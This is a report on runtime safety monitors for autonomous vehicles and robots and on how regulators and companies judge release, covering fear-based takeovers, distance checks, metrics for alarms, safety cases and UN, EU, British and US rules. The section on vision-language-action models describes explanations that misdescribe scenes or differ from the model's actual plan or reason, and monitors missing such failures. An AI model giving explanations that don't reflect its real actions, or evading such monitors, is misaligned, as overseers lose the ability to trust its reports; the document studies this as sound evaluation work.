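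The system then imitates the expert's actions, giving more weight to those it estimates would have led to a better outcome than its own. An expert action with the same estimated value as the system's own gets a weight of 1, one whose value is one unit higher gets 2.7, and one whose value is one unit lower gets 0.37.

Hu and colleagues tested the trained system on 100 scenarios based on Waymo recordings, modified to make other vehicles drive more dangerously. It crashed in 13.2% of them, compared with 43.8% for standard reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and 29.0% for an earlier method that also predicts risk. In the unmodified scenarios, the rates were 8.8%, 21.2% and 12.4%. In another simulation, fear and takeovers both rose when the car switched to an unfamiliar route, then declined as it learned.

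The only physical tests used a small indoor robot moving at less than half a metre per second. It completed all 80 trials across four tasks, which rules out a failure rate above about 4% with 95% confidence, but only for those tasks.

The crash rates measure what the system learned, not whether its warnings were accurate. Hu and colleagues don't report how many dangerous situations the fear score missed or how many takeovers were unnecessary. In the Waymo-based tests, the expert was another trained driving program that could take over immediately, which a remote human operator couldn't do.

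Hu and colleagues describe the uncertainty term as epistemic uncertainty, but they calculate it by averaging the spread that each network predicts, not by measuring how much the networks disagree. The term would therefore stay low if all the networks were confident but contradicted one another. Curiosity might reveal the problem, but only after the car has acted and observed the result.

### Checking the planned path

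Another type of monitor calculates whether the planned path is physically safe, given the positions and speeds of nearby road users. It doesn't assess whether the software is reliable. A common score is time to collision, with a threshold based on how quickly the car can brake.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at Mobileye proposed in 2017, sets minimum safe distances. For a car following another, the minimum is

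distance = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*c*)

where *v* is the following car's speed, *t* its reaction time, *a* the most it might accelerate before reacting, and *b* the braking it can be relied on to achieve. The car in front has speed *u* and might brake as hard as *c*. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, with a reaction time of half a second, *a* = 2, *b* = 5 and *c* = 8 m/s², the minimum distance is about 29 metres. The monitor rejects any plan that brings the car closer.

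Such checks are fast, and engineers can explain every alarm. They can catch a dangerous plan even when the scene looks ordinary and the planner's confidence is high. But Cheng and colleagues point out that each indicator usually covers one kind of conflict, so a situation with several road users may pass every check and still end in a crash.

The checks also depend on correct information about the surroundings. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 m/s that needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a safety margin. If something blocks its view and it can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear space, a monitor should reject the movement, but the same calculation approves it if an outdated map shows the aisle as empty. No distance check can protect a cyclist whom the perception system has missed. Subtracting the uncertainty from each measured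 distance helps when positions are imprecise, but not when the system has failed to detect an object.

A plan can also be wrong without risking an immediate collision. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) studies vehicles that skip a required checkpoint or enter a forbidden area. In that paper, a monitor that considered only driving risk detected none of these faults, and vehicles entered forbidden areas as often as with no monitor. The proposed monitor also predicts where each command will lead and rejects it if the vehicle could no longer complete its route within the rules. The Waymos that drove into closed freeway lanes without hitting anything made a similar error. A monitor could catch this error only if its map showed the closure or it recognised the cones.

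### End-to-end models and their explanations

Most of these checks work best on modular software, which produces object lists, predicted movements and a planned path. An end-to-end model uses one network to turn camera images into a path. A monitor can still check the path, but it may have no object list to compare with another sensor's unless engineers add a separate perception system. Engineers also have more trouble telling whether a bad path arose because the model missed a pedestrian or misjudged where the pedestrian would go.

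Some newer models, known as vision-language-action models, also explain their plans in words. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) tested whether a monitor could use these explanations to detect errors. The study collected 150 explanations and paths from Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from NVIDIA, in a simulator that reconstructs scenes from real drives.

They first judged whether each explanation matched the scene, proposed a safe action and made sense. A third of the explanations failed, mostly because they described the scene wrongly, for instance by citing a vehicle ahead that was in the next lane. Explanations were sound in 61 of 75 cases of lane keeping but only 16 of 42 lane changes. Of the 100 sound explanations, 26 didn't match the path the model planned. For example, the explanation might describe a full stop when the planned path only slowed the vehicle.

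To detect mismatches automatically, Yu and colleagues gave the explanation and the path to a second AI model, the judge, which rated their agreement from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 or 2 raised an alarm. The judge often made mistakes on bends when it was given only raw coordinates. In one case, Alpamayo's explanation was that it would move slightly left to avoid a bin, but the path ended 6.6 metres to the right because the road curved that way. Relative to the lane, the car had moved from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left, as described. All four judges they tried were more accurate when they were also given positions relative to the lane.

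They then compared several monitors on the 100 cases with sound explanations, nine of which had unsafe paths, and on 15 unsafe paths from deliberately hazardous scenes:

| Monitor | Unsafe paths flagged (of 9) | False alarms (of 91 safe paths) | Unsafe paths flagged in hazardous scenes (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle, simple version | 3 | 16 | 1 |
| SelfOracle, variational version | 0 | 3 | 2 |
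| Any road user within two seconds' reach | 4 | 33 | 4 |
| Explanation check, fixed rules | 2 | 20 | 4 |
| Explanation check with lane positions, Claude Opus 5.5 as judge | 7 | 18 | 7 |
| Explanation check with lane positions, Jev 1.14 as judge | 7 | 38 | 10 |

The explanation checks with lane positions found the most unsafe paths, seven of nine, but with so few cases the true detection rate could be anywhere from 40% to 97%. Yu and colleagues describe the monitors that don't use the explanation as simple reference points, and say that better ones might find more. They also adapted SelfOracle to the simulator and trained it on their own data, so it may perform differently in its original setting.

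Speed is another obstacle. Alpamayo produces a new plan every tenth of a second, but the judge DeepSeek V4.1 Flash typically took 3.75 seconds to check one. Jev 1.14 took about a tenth of a second but raised the most false alarms, and Yu and colleagues didn't time Claude Opus 5.5. For another judge, raising an alarm only after two mismatches in a row increased the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but reduced the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%. The alarms never controlled the simulated car, so the study doesn't show whether acting on them would prevent crashes.

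The comparison also included only explanations that people had judged to be sound. A car would have to make that judgement itself, and a false explanation can still match a dangerous path. For example, the model might wrongly describe the next lane as clear and plan to move into it.

Even if a model's explanation is true, it may not be the reason for the model's action. According to Yu and colleagues, one earlier study found that Alpamayo 1.5's explanations influence its driving, while those of another model, ORION, do not. Another found that further training often improved the paths of Alpamayo models while their explanations stayed the same or got worse. Suppose a model's explanation is that it is slowing for a red light, but it is responding to the brake lights of the car in front. The explanation matches both the scene and the path, so the check finds no problem. The error would appear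 only when the car reached a red light with no car ahead.

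## Testing whether the system knows its limits

Testers measure a monitor's missed failures, false alarms and warning time separately, because a monitor that raises an alarm before every crash can still be useless if it also raises one every few minutes or warns too late for the car to stop. To find out how much safer the monitor makes the car, they must combine these results with the failure rate of the driving software.

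### Running the test

Testers first define the failure that the monitor should predict. For the collision monitor EvoEye, Cheng and colleagues labelled a frame unsafe if a collision followed within three seconds, the upper end of the 0.5 to 3 seconds before impact that earlier research had treated as useful for preventive action. The broader definition that Or prefers also counts it as a failure when a system approves an action on insufficient evidence, even if nothing goes wrong. That gives testers more failures to count, but somebody has to judge how much evidence was enough.

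The test also needs enough failures. Cheng and colleagues simulated highway cut-ins and a busy junction for 12 hours each, with random speeds and timings. When failures are too rare to collect, testers can inject them, for example by blurring a camera image or deleting a pedestrian from the list of detected objects.

The alarm threshold has to be set on data that is in neither the training set nor the final test set. Cheng and colleagues trained on the first six hours of data, used a quarter of the remainder to set the threshold and kept the rest for the test. Frames from the same drive should stay in the same set, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and splitting them would put near-copies of the training data in the test.

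These results are for a threshold set to flag 5% of safe frames. The figures for safe scenarios and safe frames are calculated from the detection rates and the shares of alarms that were correct, both of which Cheng and colleagues report.

| | Highway cut-ins | Junction |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions preceded by at least one alarm | 25 of 25 | 98 of 99 |
| Safe scenarios with at least one alarm | 42 of 50 | 26 of 33 |
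| Unsafe frames flagged | 49% | 65% |
| Safe frames flagged | 7.0% | 4.8% |

The first row looks almost perfect, but the monitor also raised an alarm in most of the scenarios that ended safely. Some of those may have been close calls. The highway false-alarm rate was 7.0% instead of the intended 5%. *RESCUE* (2026), which evaluates monitors for robots rather than cars, found a much larger gap in one monitor, which was set for 5% false alarms but produced 26.5%.

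An alarm should count as a detection only if it comes at a useful time. In the highway test, a simple check of safe following distances raised an alarm in 3 of the 25 collision scenarios, but never within the three seconds before impact. At the junction, a time-to-collision check caught all 99 collisions, but typically only 1.1 seconds before impact. With that much warning, a car travelling at 50 km/h towards a stationary obstacle would still hit it at about 38 km/h, assuming a half-second reaction and braking of 5 m/s². In one comparison in *RESCUE*, each monitor raised its alarm too late for the robot to recover in more than half of the episodes where timing could be compared.

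### Scoring the alarms

Lowering the threshold catches more failures but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under this curve, called AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen good case.

Another measure is the false-alarm rate at a fixed detection rate, such as the 80% used in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022).

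Both measures can be misleading for a car. Suppose monitor A scores half of all failures above every other case, but doesn't separate the remaining failures from good cases. Monitor B scores half of the good cases below every other case, but doesn't separate the remaining good cases from failures.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| False-alarm rate at 80% detection | 60% | 40% |
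| Detection rate at 1% false alarms | 50.5% | 2% |

AUROC doesn't distinguish between the two monitors, and B scores better on the second measure. But no car could operate with false alarms in 40% of its checks. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, A catches half of the failures and B catches almost none. Testers should therefore first set a false-alarm rate that is acceptable for the car, then compare the monitors' detection rates at that level.

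A risk-coverage curve shows what remains after the monitor rejects the cases with the highest scores:

coverage = accepted cases / all cases

risk = failures among accepted cases / accepted cases

Advani and colleagues plotted this curve for the path planner VAD, whose plans failed in 31.4% of frames. They counted a plan as a failure if it was on average more than two metres from the human driver's path or hit a road user whom the human avoided. When their best monitor rejected the riskiest 20% of frames, 17.1% of the remaining plans were failures. A perfect monitor would have left 14.2%, because more than 20% of all the plans were failures.

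*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) recommends dividing the accepted failures by all cases instead. This gives the share of all cases that are silent failures, meaning failures that raise no alarm. For VAD, it is 13.6%. The change matters most at low coverage. If a monitor accepts 10 cases out of 1,000 and one is wrong, the ordinary risk is 10%, but silent failures make up 0.1% of all cases.

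Risk-coverage curves also depend on the model's underlying accuracy, so if two monitors are equally good, the one paired with the better model can look superior. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* avoids the curves for this reason. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) objects that scoring a monitor without regard to its model also has serious pitfalls. AUROC is useful for comparing monitors on the same driving software, but a decision about the whole car has to include the software's failure rate.

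### Why rare failures are different

Failures are far more common in many test sets than on the road. Suppose a monitor detects 99% of failures and raises false alarms in 1% of good cases. If half of the test cases are failures, 99 out of 100 alarms are correct. If one case in 100,000 is a failure, only about 1 alarm in 1,000 is correct. The detection rate, the false-alarm rate and AUROC are the same in both situations.

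In Cheng and colleagues' junction test, 15% of frames were unsafe and 71% of the monitor's flags were correct. For a car that averages 25 mph and crashes once per 100,000 miles, one frame in 4.8 million falls within three seconds of a crash. If the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about one flag in 350,000 would be correct.

Proving a high detection rate also takes many failures. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 99% of failures, testers need 299 failures, all of them detected. The 25 highway collisions were all detected, but so few can only show a detection rate of at least 89% at the same confidence. At one failure per 100,000 miles, collecting 299 on the road would take about 30 million miles, so testers rely on simulated and injected failures.

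### What a monitor adds to reliability

A monitor prevents a failure only if it warns in time and the car then responds successfully:

remaining failure rate = software's failure rate × (1 − share warned in time × share of responses that succeed)

Suppose the driving software fails once per 100,000 miles, the monitor warns in time in 99% of those cases, and the response succeeds in 95% of the cases with a timely warning:

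1/100,000 × (1 − 0.99 × 0.95) = about 6 failures per 10 million miles

The car improves from 5 nines per mile to 6.2. The monitor catches 99% of failures, which would add two nines if the response always worked, but the response works only 95% of the time, so the gain is 1.2. A perfect monitor would raise the gain only to 1.3 nines, whereas improving the response to 99% would raise it to 1.7. To gain two nines, the monitor and the response would each have to work about 99.5% of the time.

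Late warnings reduce the gain further. If half of its alarms came too late to act on, the monitor would add only 0.3 nines of reliability.

### Counting false alarms

The formula leaves out false alarms, which occur when nothing is wrong. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, or 1,440 per mile at 25 mph. If one check in 10,000 raises a false alarm, the vehicle will have one about every seven miles, or 14,400 for each real failure of the driving software.

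If the car brakes hard at every alarm, the false alarms may cause more crashes than the monitor prevents. If one false alarm in 100,000 led to a failure as serious as those the monitor is meant to stop, that would add about 14 failures per 10 million miles to the 6 that remain, and the gain would fall from 1.2 nines to 0.7. At about one in 15,000, the car would be safer without the monitor. Frequent alarms therefore need a mild response, such as slowing slightly. Asking for remote help each time would be impractical, because a fleet of 1,000 cars would send 3,600 needless requests an hour.

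A common way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several alarms in a row. But whatever causes a false alarm in one frame is usually still there in the next, so the checks aren't independent. If they were, three consecutive false alarms would occur about once in a trillion checks. In the highway test, requiring three flagged frames in a row reduced the number of safe scenarios with an alarm only from 42 to 39. At a stricter threshold, it reduced that number from 30 to 19, but collisions detected also fell from 21 to 16.

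*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three separate measures for evaluating a monitor. Safety gain is the improvement in safety from adding the monitor, which can be negative. Residual hazard is the danger that remains, and availability cost is the performance lost to interventions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies these measures to software that helps aircraft land by camera. Checking the operating limits and looking for unfamiliar images lowered the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.127, at an availability cost of 0.275. The availability cost is high partly because the image detector may reject foggy views that the landing software handles well. An aircraft can abort the landing and try again, but a car that stops unnecessarily may block a lane.

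### When the monitor shares the driver's blind spots

Using 99% in the reliability calculation assumes that whatever makes the driving software fail doesn't also make the monitor more likely to miss the failure. Using the 95% involves a similar assumption about the response. A detection rate measured on injected faults may not apply to the software's failures on the road.

Suppose a tenth of the software's failures have causes that also blind the monitor, such as low sun in a camera they share. If the monitor still warns in 99% of the other cases, the car has about 15 failures per 10 million miles instead of 6, and the gain is 0.8 nines. Even preventing all of the other failures would raise the gain to only one nine. Pairs of sensors have the same common-cause problem.

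The overlap can also grow as the driving software improves. Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car with a learned controller and a separate monitor that could trigger emergency action. Improving the controller sometimes made the monitor less effective, and further training could make the controller safer but the vehicle as a whole less safe.

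Suppose the driving software has 100 failures per 10 million miles, and the monitor and response prevent 90 of them from causing harm. Retraining eliminates 80 of those 90 but introduces five new failures that the monitor can't detect. The software's failures fall from 100 to 25, while the car's rise from 10 to 15. Developers therefore need to test the monitor again whenever they update the software it watches, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

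### The audit of latent-space monitors

In their 2026 audit, Advani and colleagues found no clear benefit from adding a network's internal features, or latent space, to a monitor that already used the network's visible outputs. Only such a comparison shows whether internal access adds anything beyond the outputs. For LaneSegNet, adding the internal features changed AUROC by −0.014 (95% interval −0.035 to +0.008), so any real benefit was probably small.

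Detecting unusual features worked moderately well for LaneSegNet but was little or no better than guessing for VAD, with an AUROC of 0.50 using image features and 0.53 using features from VAD's overhead view of the scene.

The audit also found that some high scores were misleading. One test counted a failure when the planned path ended more than 10 degrees off the human driver's heading. Such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads, so a monitor can score well by detecting turns. The best monitor had an AUROC of 0.925, but a predictor given only the route command (turn or go straight) reached 0.795. On sharply curved paths, where a warning would be most useful, every monitor performed close to chance. *RESCUE* found a similar problem in robots, where correcting for the length of each attempt lowered one monitor's AUROC from 0.979 to 0.637.

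Measured performance depended as much on the definition of failure as on the choice of monitor. AUROC was 0.92 when failure meant straying from the human driver's path, but only about 0.70 when it meant coming within a metre of another road user. Coming too close to other road users is nearer to what a safety monitor needs to predict.

Because the data was recorded, the car never followed VAD's plans, and the test could not show whether a bad plan would have led to a crash. The LaneSegNet test also excluded frames in which no predicted lane matched a real one, which may have removed some of the worst failures. But the method is a good example for other tests because it compares each monitor with a simple alternative and repeats the comparison for several definitions of failure.

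### What the safety-assurance review found

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews methods for detecting unfamiliar input in cars, robots, ships and other machines. It sorts the methods by the stage of development at which each could support a safety argument. A detector can be useful long before a vehicle is on the road, for example by revealing gaps in the training data.

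They mainly criticize some researchers for treating a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. They write that "even performing correctly 99% of the time does not guarantee safety," because the other 1% can include serious hazards. They want developers to specify a false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate before building the detector. For safety-critical uses, they consider keeping misses low more important than a high AUROC, but warn that too many false alarms would slow the system and make its operators distrust it.

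The review also found weaknesses in how researchers test detectors. Results depend heavily on which unfamiliar examples the testers choose, and examples that closely resemble the training data are the hardest to detect. Most methods have been tried only on small or medium-sized datasets. Very few papers report how long a detector takes to run, and even fewer give the worst case, which matters if the car has only a second to react. Detectors based on large pretrained models are also hard to test, because the models' training data may include the supposedly unfamiliar examples.

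Hodge and colleagues ran no experiments, so their review can't show which detector would work best on a car. Their criticism is still well founded, because the same 99% can mean a gain of 1.2 nines or a car that is less safe than before, depending on the response to alarms and the number of false ones.

### Choosing cases for conditions nobody listed

Testers can't list every unfamiliar condition, but they can look for different kinds of gap. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its operational design domain (ODD). A rare European sign is inside the ODD but may have too few training images, and the network may fail to learn another European sign even with enough images. A test that used only foreign signs would miss these gaps inside the ODD, which a check of the operating limits doesn't detect either.

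Testers can remove a whole category, such as horse-drawn carts, from the training data and then test the monitor on it. They should repeat this with several categories, preferably chosen by people who didn't build the monitor. They can also thicken simulated fog in small steps and check that the monitor starts to warn before the driving software starts to fail.

The test also needs cases that are unfamiliar but harmless. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot that was trained in buildings with white ceilings and should still work normally under black ones.

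Automated searches can find cases that people wouldn't think of. With six hours of simulation, EvoEye's search for its monitor's errors beat random and collision-seeking searches by up to 13.2 points on the F1 score in unsafe situations that the monitor had previously missed. The F1 score combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. The search could vary only 20 settings on the highway and 10 at the junction, so it couldn't find a hazard such as a fallen load if no setting produced one.

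Road data can give a rough estimate of how often unexpected events will have causes that engineers haven't seen before. Suppose engineers sort 5,000 unexpected events by cause and find 40 causes that appear only once. A statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate puts the chance that the next unexpected event has a new cause at about 40/5,000, or 0.8%. The estimate applies only to driving similar to that in the data, and it doesn't show how dangerous the new cause will be.

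### What records from the road can show

Engineers can estimate the false-alarm rate under real conditions by reviewing whether each stop and each request for remote help was necessary. This is often as uncertain as judging whether a test driver needed to take over. Simulating what would have happened without the stop or request can help, and so can running a new monitor silently, so that its alarms don't affect the driving.

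Missed warnings are harder to find because they leave no alarm to review. Checking random drives reveals only common errors. If a failure occurs once per 100,000 miles, a 1,000-mile sample has about a 1% chance of containing one. Engineers can find more missed warnings by reviewing crashes, hard braking and complaints. They can also process old recordings with slower, more accurate software to identify pedestrians that the car detected late or not at all.

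These records can also show which part of the protection failed. The Waymo that drove into floodwater had detected the water and slowed down, and the one that passed a school bus in Austin had stopped and requested help. In both cases the response failed after the warning had worked, so a more sensitive monitor wouldn't have solved the problem. The Waymos that missed ramp closure signs in Phoenix had no such warning.

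Those details became public through recall filings and a federal investigation. Waymo and Tesla publish crashes and driverless miles, but crash statistics don't include false alarms, requests for help or missed warnings. The federal crash-reporting order doesn't supply this information either, because a needless stop or a missed warning that harms nobody isn't a crash. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a low crash rate comes from software that seldom fails or from monitors that catch its failures. Publishing the number of help requests per mile wouldn't be enough to distinguish the two, because that number falls both when the software improves and when the monitor misses more problems.

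## Making the safety case and deciding on release

Before a driverless car carries the public, someone has to decide whether the crash estimates, component tests and monitor tests together justify releasing it. They usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Railways, nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms had safety cases long before cars did. Several regulators now build their rules for automated driving around safety cases, so the rules mostly govern how a company shows that its car is safe. Few of them set a maximum crash rate.

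### One branch of a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system. Engineers divide it into narrower claims, explain why it follows from them, and keep dividing until a test, an analysis or a record can support each claim directly. The top claim has to name the software version, the place and the conditions, because the evidence applies only to those. The *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance Framework* (2023), from the British engineering company HORIBA MIRA, requires a real, defined location because parts of the case, such as a safety review of the route, depend on it.

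Suppose a taxi company wants to release one version of its software in one city. Part of its safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. The service is acceptably safe in this city | Claims 2 and 3, with others on cybersecurity, maintenance and risks to particular groups |
| 2. The cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets, who have 2 per million miles | 2.4 million driverless miles with one injury crash |
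| 3. When a car meets a limit that nobody planned for, such as a flooded street, it copes safely at least 94% of the time | Claims 4 and 5 |
| 4. The car notices at least 99% of these limits in time | 299 staged limits, all noticed in time |
| 5. The car responds safely to at least 95% of the limits it notices | 59 staged responses, all safe |

If the company decided in advance to allow one crash, the mileage rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate above 1.98 injury crashes per million miles, which narrowly supports claim 2. Claim 3 comes from multiplying 99% by 95%. Claims 4 and 5 each have 95% confidence, so the company can have at least 90% confidence in the result of multiplying them.

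The crash record can't replace claim 3 if the company collected its miles in a dry summer. Suppose that in winter the cars meet an unplanned limit once every 10,000 miles, and that one in ten of the limits they mishandle leads to an injury:

1/10,000 × 6% × 1/10 = 0.6 injury crashes per million miles

The sum of this and the summer's upper limit of 1.98 exceeds the human rate of 2. Adding two upper limits is cautious, and human drivers may also crash more in winter, but the current case supports a release only for the summer. The case also leaves out deaths, and 2.4 million miles is far too short a record to measure their rate. The company would need another branch of the case for deaths, probably one that combines component tests.

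Small doubts add up as a safety case relies on more claims. If the top claim depends on ten others, each held with 95% confidence, and errors in them are independent, there is only about a 60% chance that all ten are true.

### UL 4600 and the search for gaps

UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, lists what such a safety case has to cover. The US standards organisation UL first published it in 2020, and Koopman led the drafting. It sets no acceptable crash rate and prescribes no road tests. Much of it consists of prompts, topics that the company must either address or explain omitting. They include sensor faults, maintenance and passenger behaviour. The standard also describes common mistakes in reasoning and requires an assessor independent of the developers.

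An assessor looks for reasons why each claim might be false, which safety engineers call defeaters. In the example, the assessor might discover that the company drove 2 million of its 2.4 million miles in another city with wider streets. Human drivers would average 0.8 injury crashes over the remaining 400,000 miles. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 45% chance of having no injury crashes over that distance, so Claim 2 would have almost no support.

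The staged tests need the same scrutiny. If all 299 were floods of similar depth on one test track, they are closer to one test repeated 299 times than to 299 independent tests. Claims 4 and 5 could also fail together, because low sun might hide from the camera both the water and the kerb where the car would pull over. The company also has to justify the two other figures used in the winter calculation, the frequency of unplanned limits and the share that cause injuries.

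Missing claims are harder to find than weak ones. For example, nothing in this branch covers what happens when the control centre loses its connection to 1,000 cars at once. Prompts help because they come from outside the company, but they contain only hazards that somebody has already thought of. A company can also answer every prompt with poor evidence, so an assessor who checks only that each topic appears will miss the most important problems.

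### Waymo's release criteria

Waymo has developed criteria for deciding when a new release is ready. Favaro and colleagues (2026), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out 12 of them for judging the residual risk of a deployment. Sorted by the evidence that each would normally need, they fall into three rough groups:

| Evidence | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Mainly statistical | Predicted collision risk, conservative estimate of severity, high-severity assessment, impeded progress |
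| Mainly tests of driving | Collision avoidance testing, compliance with the rules of the road, interactions with vulnerable road users, verification and validation |
| Mainly engineering and management | System safety, cybersecurity, risk management, field safety |

Several of these criteria address weaknesses in an average crash rate. A limit on impeded progress, for example, discourages needless stops. A separate criterion for vulnerable road users makes it harder to offset extra danger to cyclists with fewer minor crashes. The high-severity assessment matters because deaths are too rare to measure their rate before release. But two companies could adopt all 12 criteria and still release cars of very different quality, because each chooses its own thresholds and test methods.

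Favaro and colleagues also discuss how a company should govern the approval of a release candidate. In the US, the developer decides whether to release the driving software, since no federal agency has to approve it before release. The people who judge the residual risk therefore work for a business that benefits from the release.

Favaro and colleagues warn other companies that the criteria don't work on their own. They depend on suitable safety management and on cultural, procedural and operational conditions, and the article ends with a statement of limitations for anyone who wants to copy them. The warning is reasonable, because a predicted collision risk is of little use if engineers hesitate to report a bad simulation result, or if nobody who sees it has the authority to delay the launch. This dependence also means outsiders can't judge a release from the criteria alone.

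### The two United Nations texts

The UN's vehicle-standards forum voted for its new rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two texts with largely the same technical content. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and countries that apply it accept one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 comes under a separate 1998 agreement, whose members include the US and China, and each government decides how to put the regulation into national law.

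Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. It will take effect when that period ends in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. The global regulation already exists, but it has no effect in a country until that country's government acts.

Both texts require automated driving to be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. To show this, a manufacturer needs:

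- a safety management system covering development, production and use, with regular audits
- a safety case
- evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads
- a process for monitoring the cars in service and reporting dangerous events to the authorities
- a recorder that stores data about safety-related events.

The rules set no numerical pass mark. Their requirements for driving are general, such as the draft's rule that the system's behaviour "shall not cause a collision". Sidley analysed that draft and found no quantitative performance requirements. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

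Manufacturers also have some freedom in defining the careful driver. Under draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they are asked to explain how they apply the concept, and no single approach is presumed better. The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The duties at the edge of the operational design domain (ODD) are more specific. The manufacturer must describe the ODD, and the car must have a fallback. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, from the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, the rules divide features into those that rely on a person to take over and those that don't. Features that rely on a person must check that the person is ready before handing over control. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition, the UN's term for a minimal risk condition. GlobalAutoRegs reports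 that a late amendment to the global text also requires manufacturers to describe how each feature responds to failures, whether by fallback, redundancy or switching functions off, and to state the limits of each simulation tool.

Regulators have not yet settled some important details. Canada and several European countries have proposed that a car should stop itself instead of beginning a handover when too little time remains for the person to take control. Regulators have also postponed deciding how to treat a collision that the car's choice of stopping place may have contributed to. Japan wants them to consider end-to-end models separately because investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its cause. GlobalAutoRegs lists all three issues among the documents for the next phase of work, which has a January 2029 deadline for final amendments.

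### The EU, Britain and the United States

| Rules | Who decides on release | Number for driving safety |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | National approval authority | None |
| EU, 2022 regulation | National approval authority | Indicative: one death per ten million hours |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024, Britain | Secretary of State for Transport | None in the Act |
| US federal law | Manufacturer | None |
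| California | State agencies, through permits | None |

The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, come closest to setting a numerical target. The text adopted in 2022 suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for putting a system on the market, based on EU accident data. A manufacturer may use another measure if it shows that the remaining risk is reasonable compared with similar transport. The regulation also sets requirements for safety management, traffic scenarios, simulation and in-service reports.

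The EU figure of one death per ten million hours is about 3.6 times stricter than average US driving at 30 miles per hour. Nobody could use it as a test before release, because showing it with 95% confidence takes 30 million hours without a death. Even Waymo's record is too short. At an assumed 25 miles per hour, its 271.3 million miles took about 11 million hours and included two fatal crashes. With one death in each, that is 1.8 deaths per ten million hours, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 6.7. The rate also depends on whether to count crashes that another driver caused, as both appear to have been. The EU figure is more useful as a starting point for dividing risk among hazards. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* argues that, without a clearer definition of safety, manufacturers don't know how to address anything beyond such accident statistics.

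Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles with two aims: that authorised vehicles be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use make the roads safer than they would otherwise be. The second aim could matter even if every car drives well, since cheap robotaxis might add traffic. The government consulted on ten principles in 2026. The Act also lets ministers suspend an authorisation, and makes it a crime for a company to withhold relevant safety information or give false information.

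In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards for equipment such as brakes and lights. None of these standards tests how well software drives, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) mainly intervenes after vehicles are on the road, through investigations and recalls. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that countries are expected to start a process for adopting the global text, but may notify the UN that they can't. The law firm Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not copy the text into law. Federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that requires an assessor to judge an argument.

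NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, safety management and remote assistance. It opened the consultation on 31 July 2026 and plans to accept comments for a year, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace the current mix of state rules with a clearer federal framework.

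Until then, states have more control over where driverless cars operate. In California a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to deploy them, and one from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. The DMV's 2018 deployment rules required the company to certify that it had tested its vehicles and was satisfied that they were safe. The DMV's main power is to withdraw or restrict the permit. It suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, and it banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026.

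### Judging an argument or setting a pass mark

Some requirements can be checked with a fixed test. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) contrasts two clauses of UN Regulation 157, the older rules for automated lane keeping. One sets minimum following distances, which at 60 km/h means staying 1.6 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. A tester can measure that gap and decide whether the car passed. The other forbids collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, so someone must first establish which collisions those are and then show that the car avoids them in every relevant scenario.

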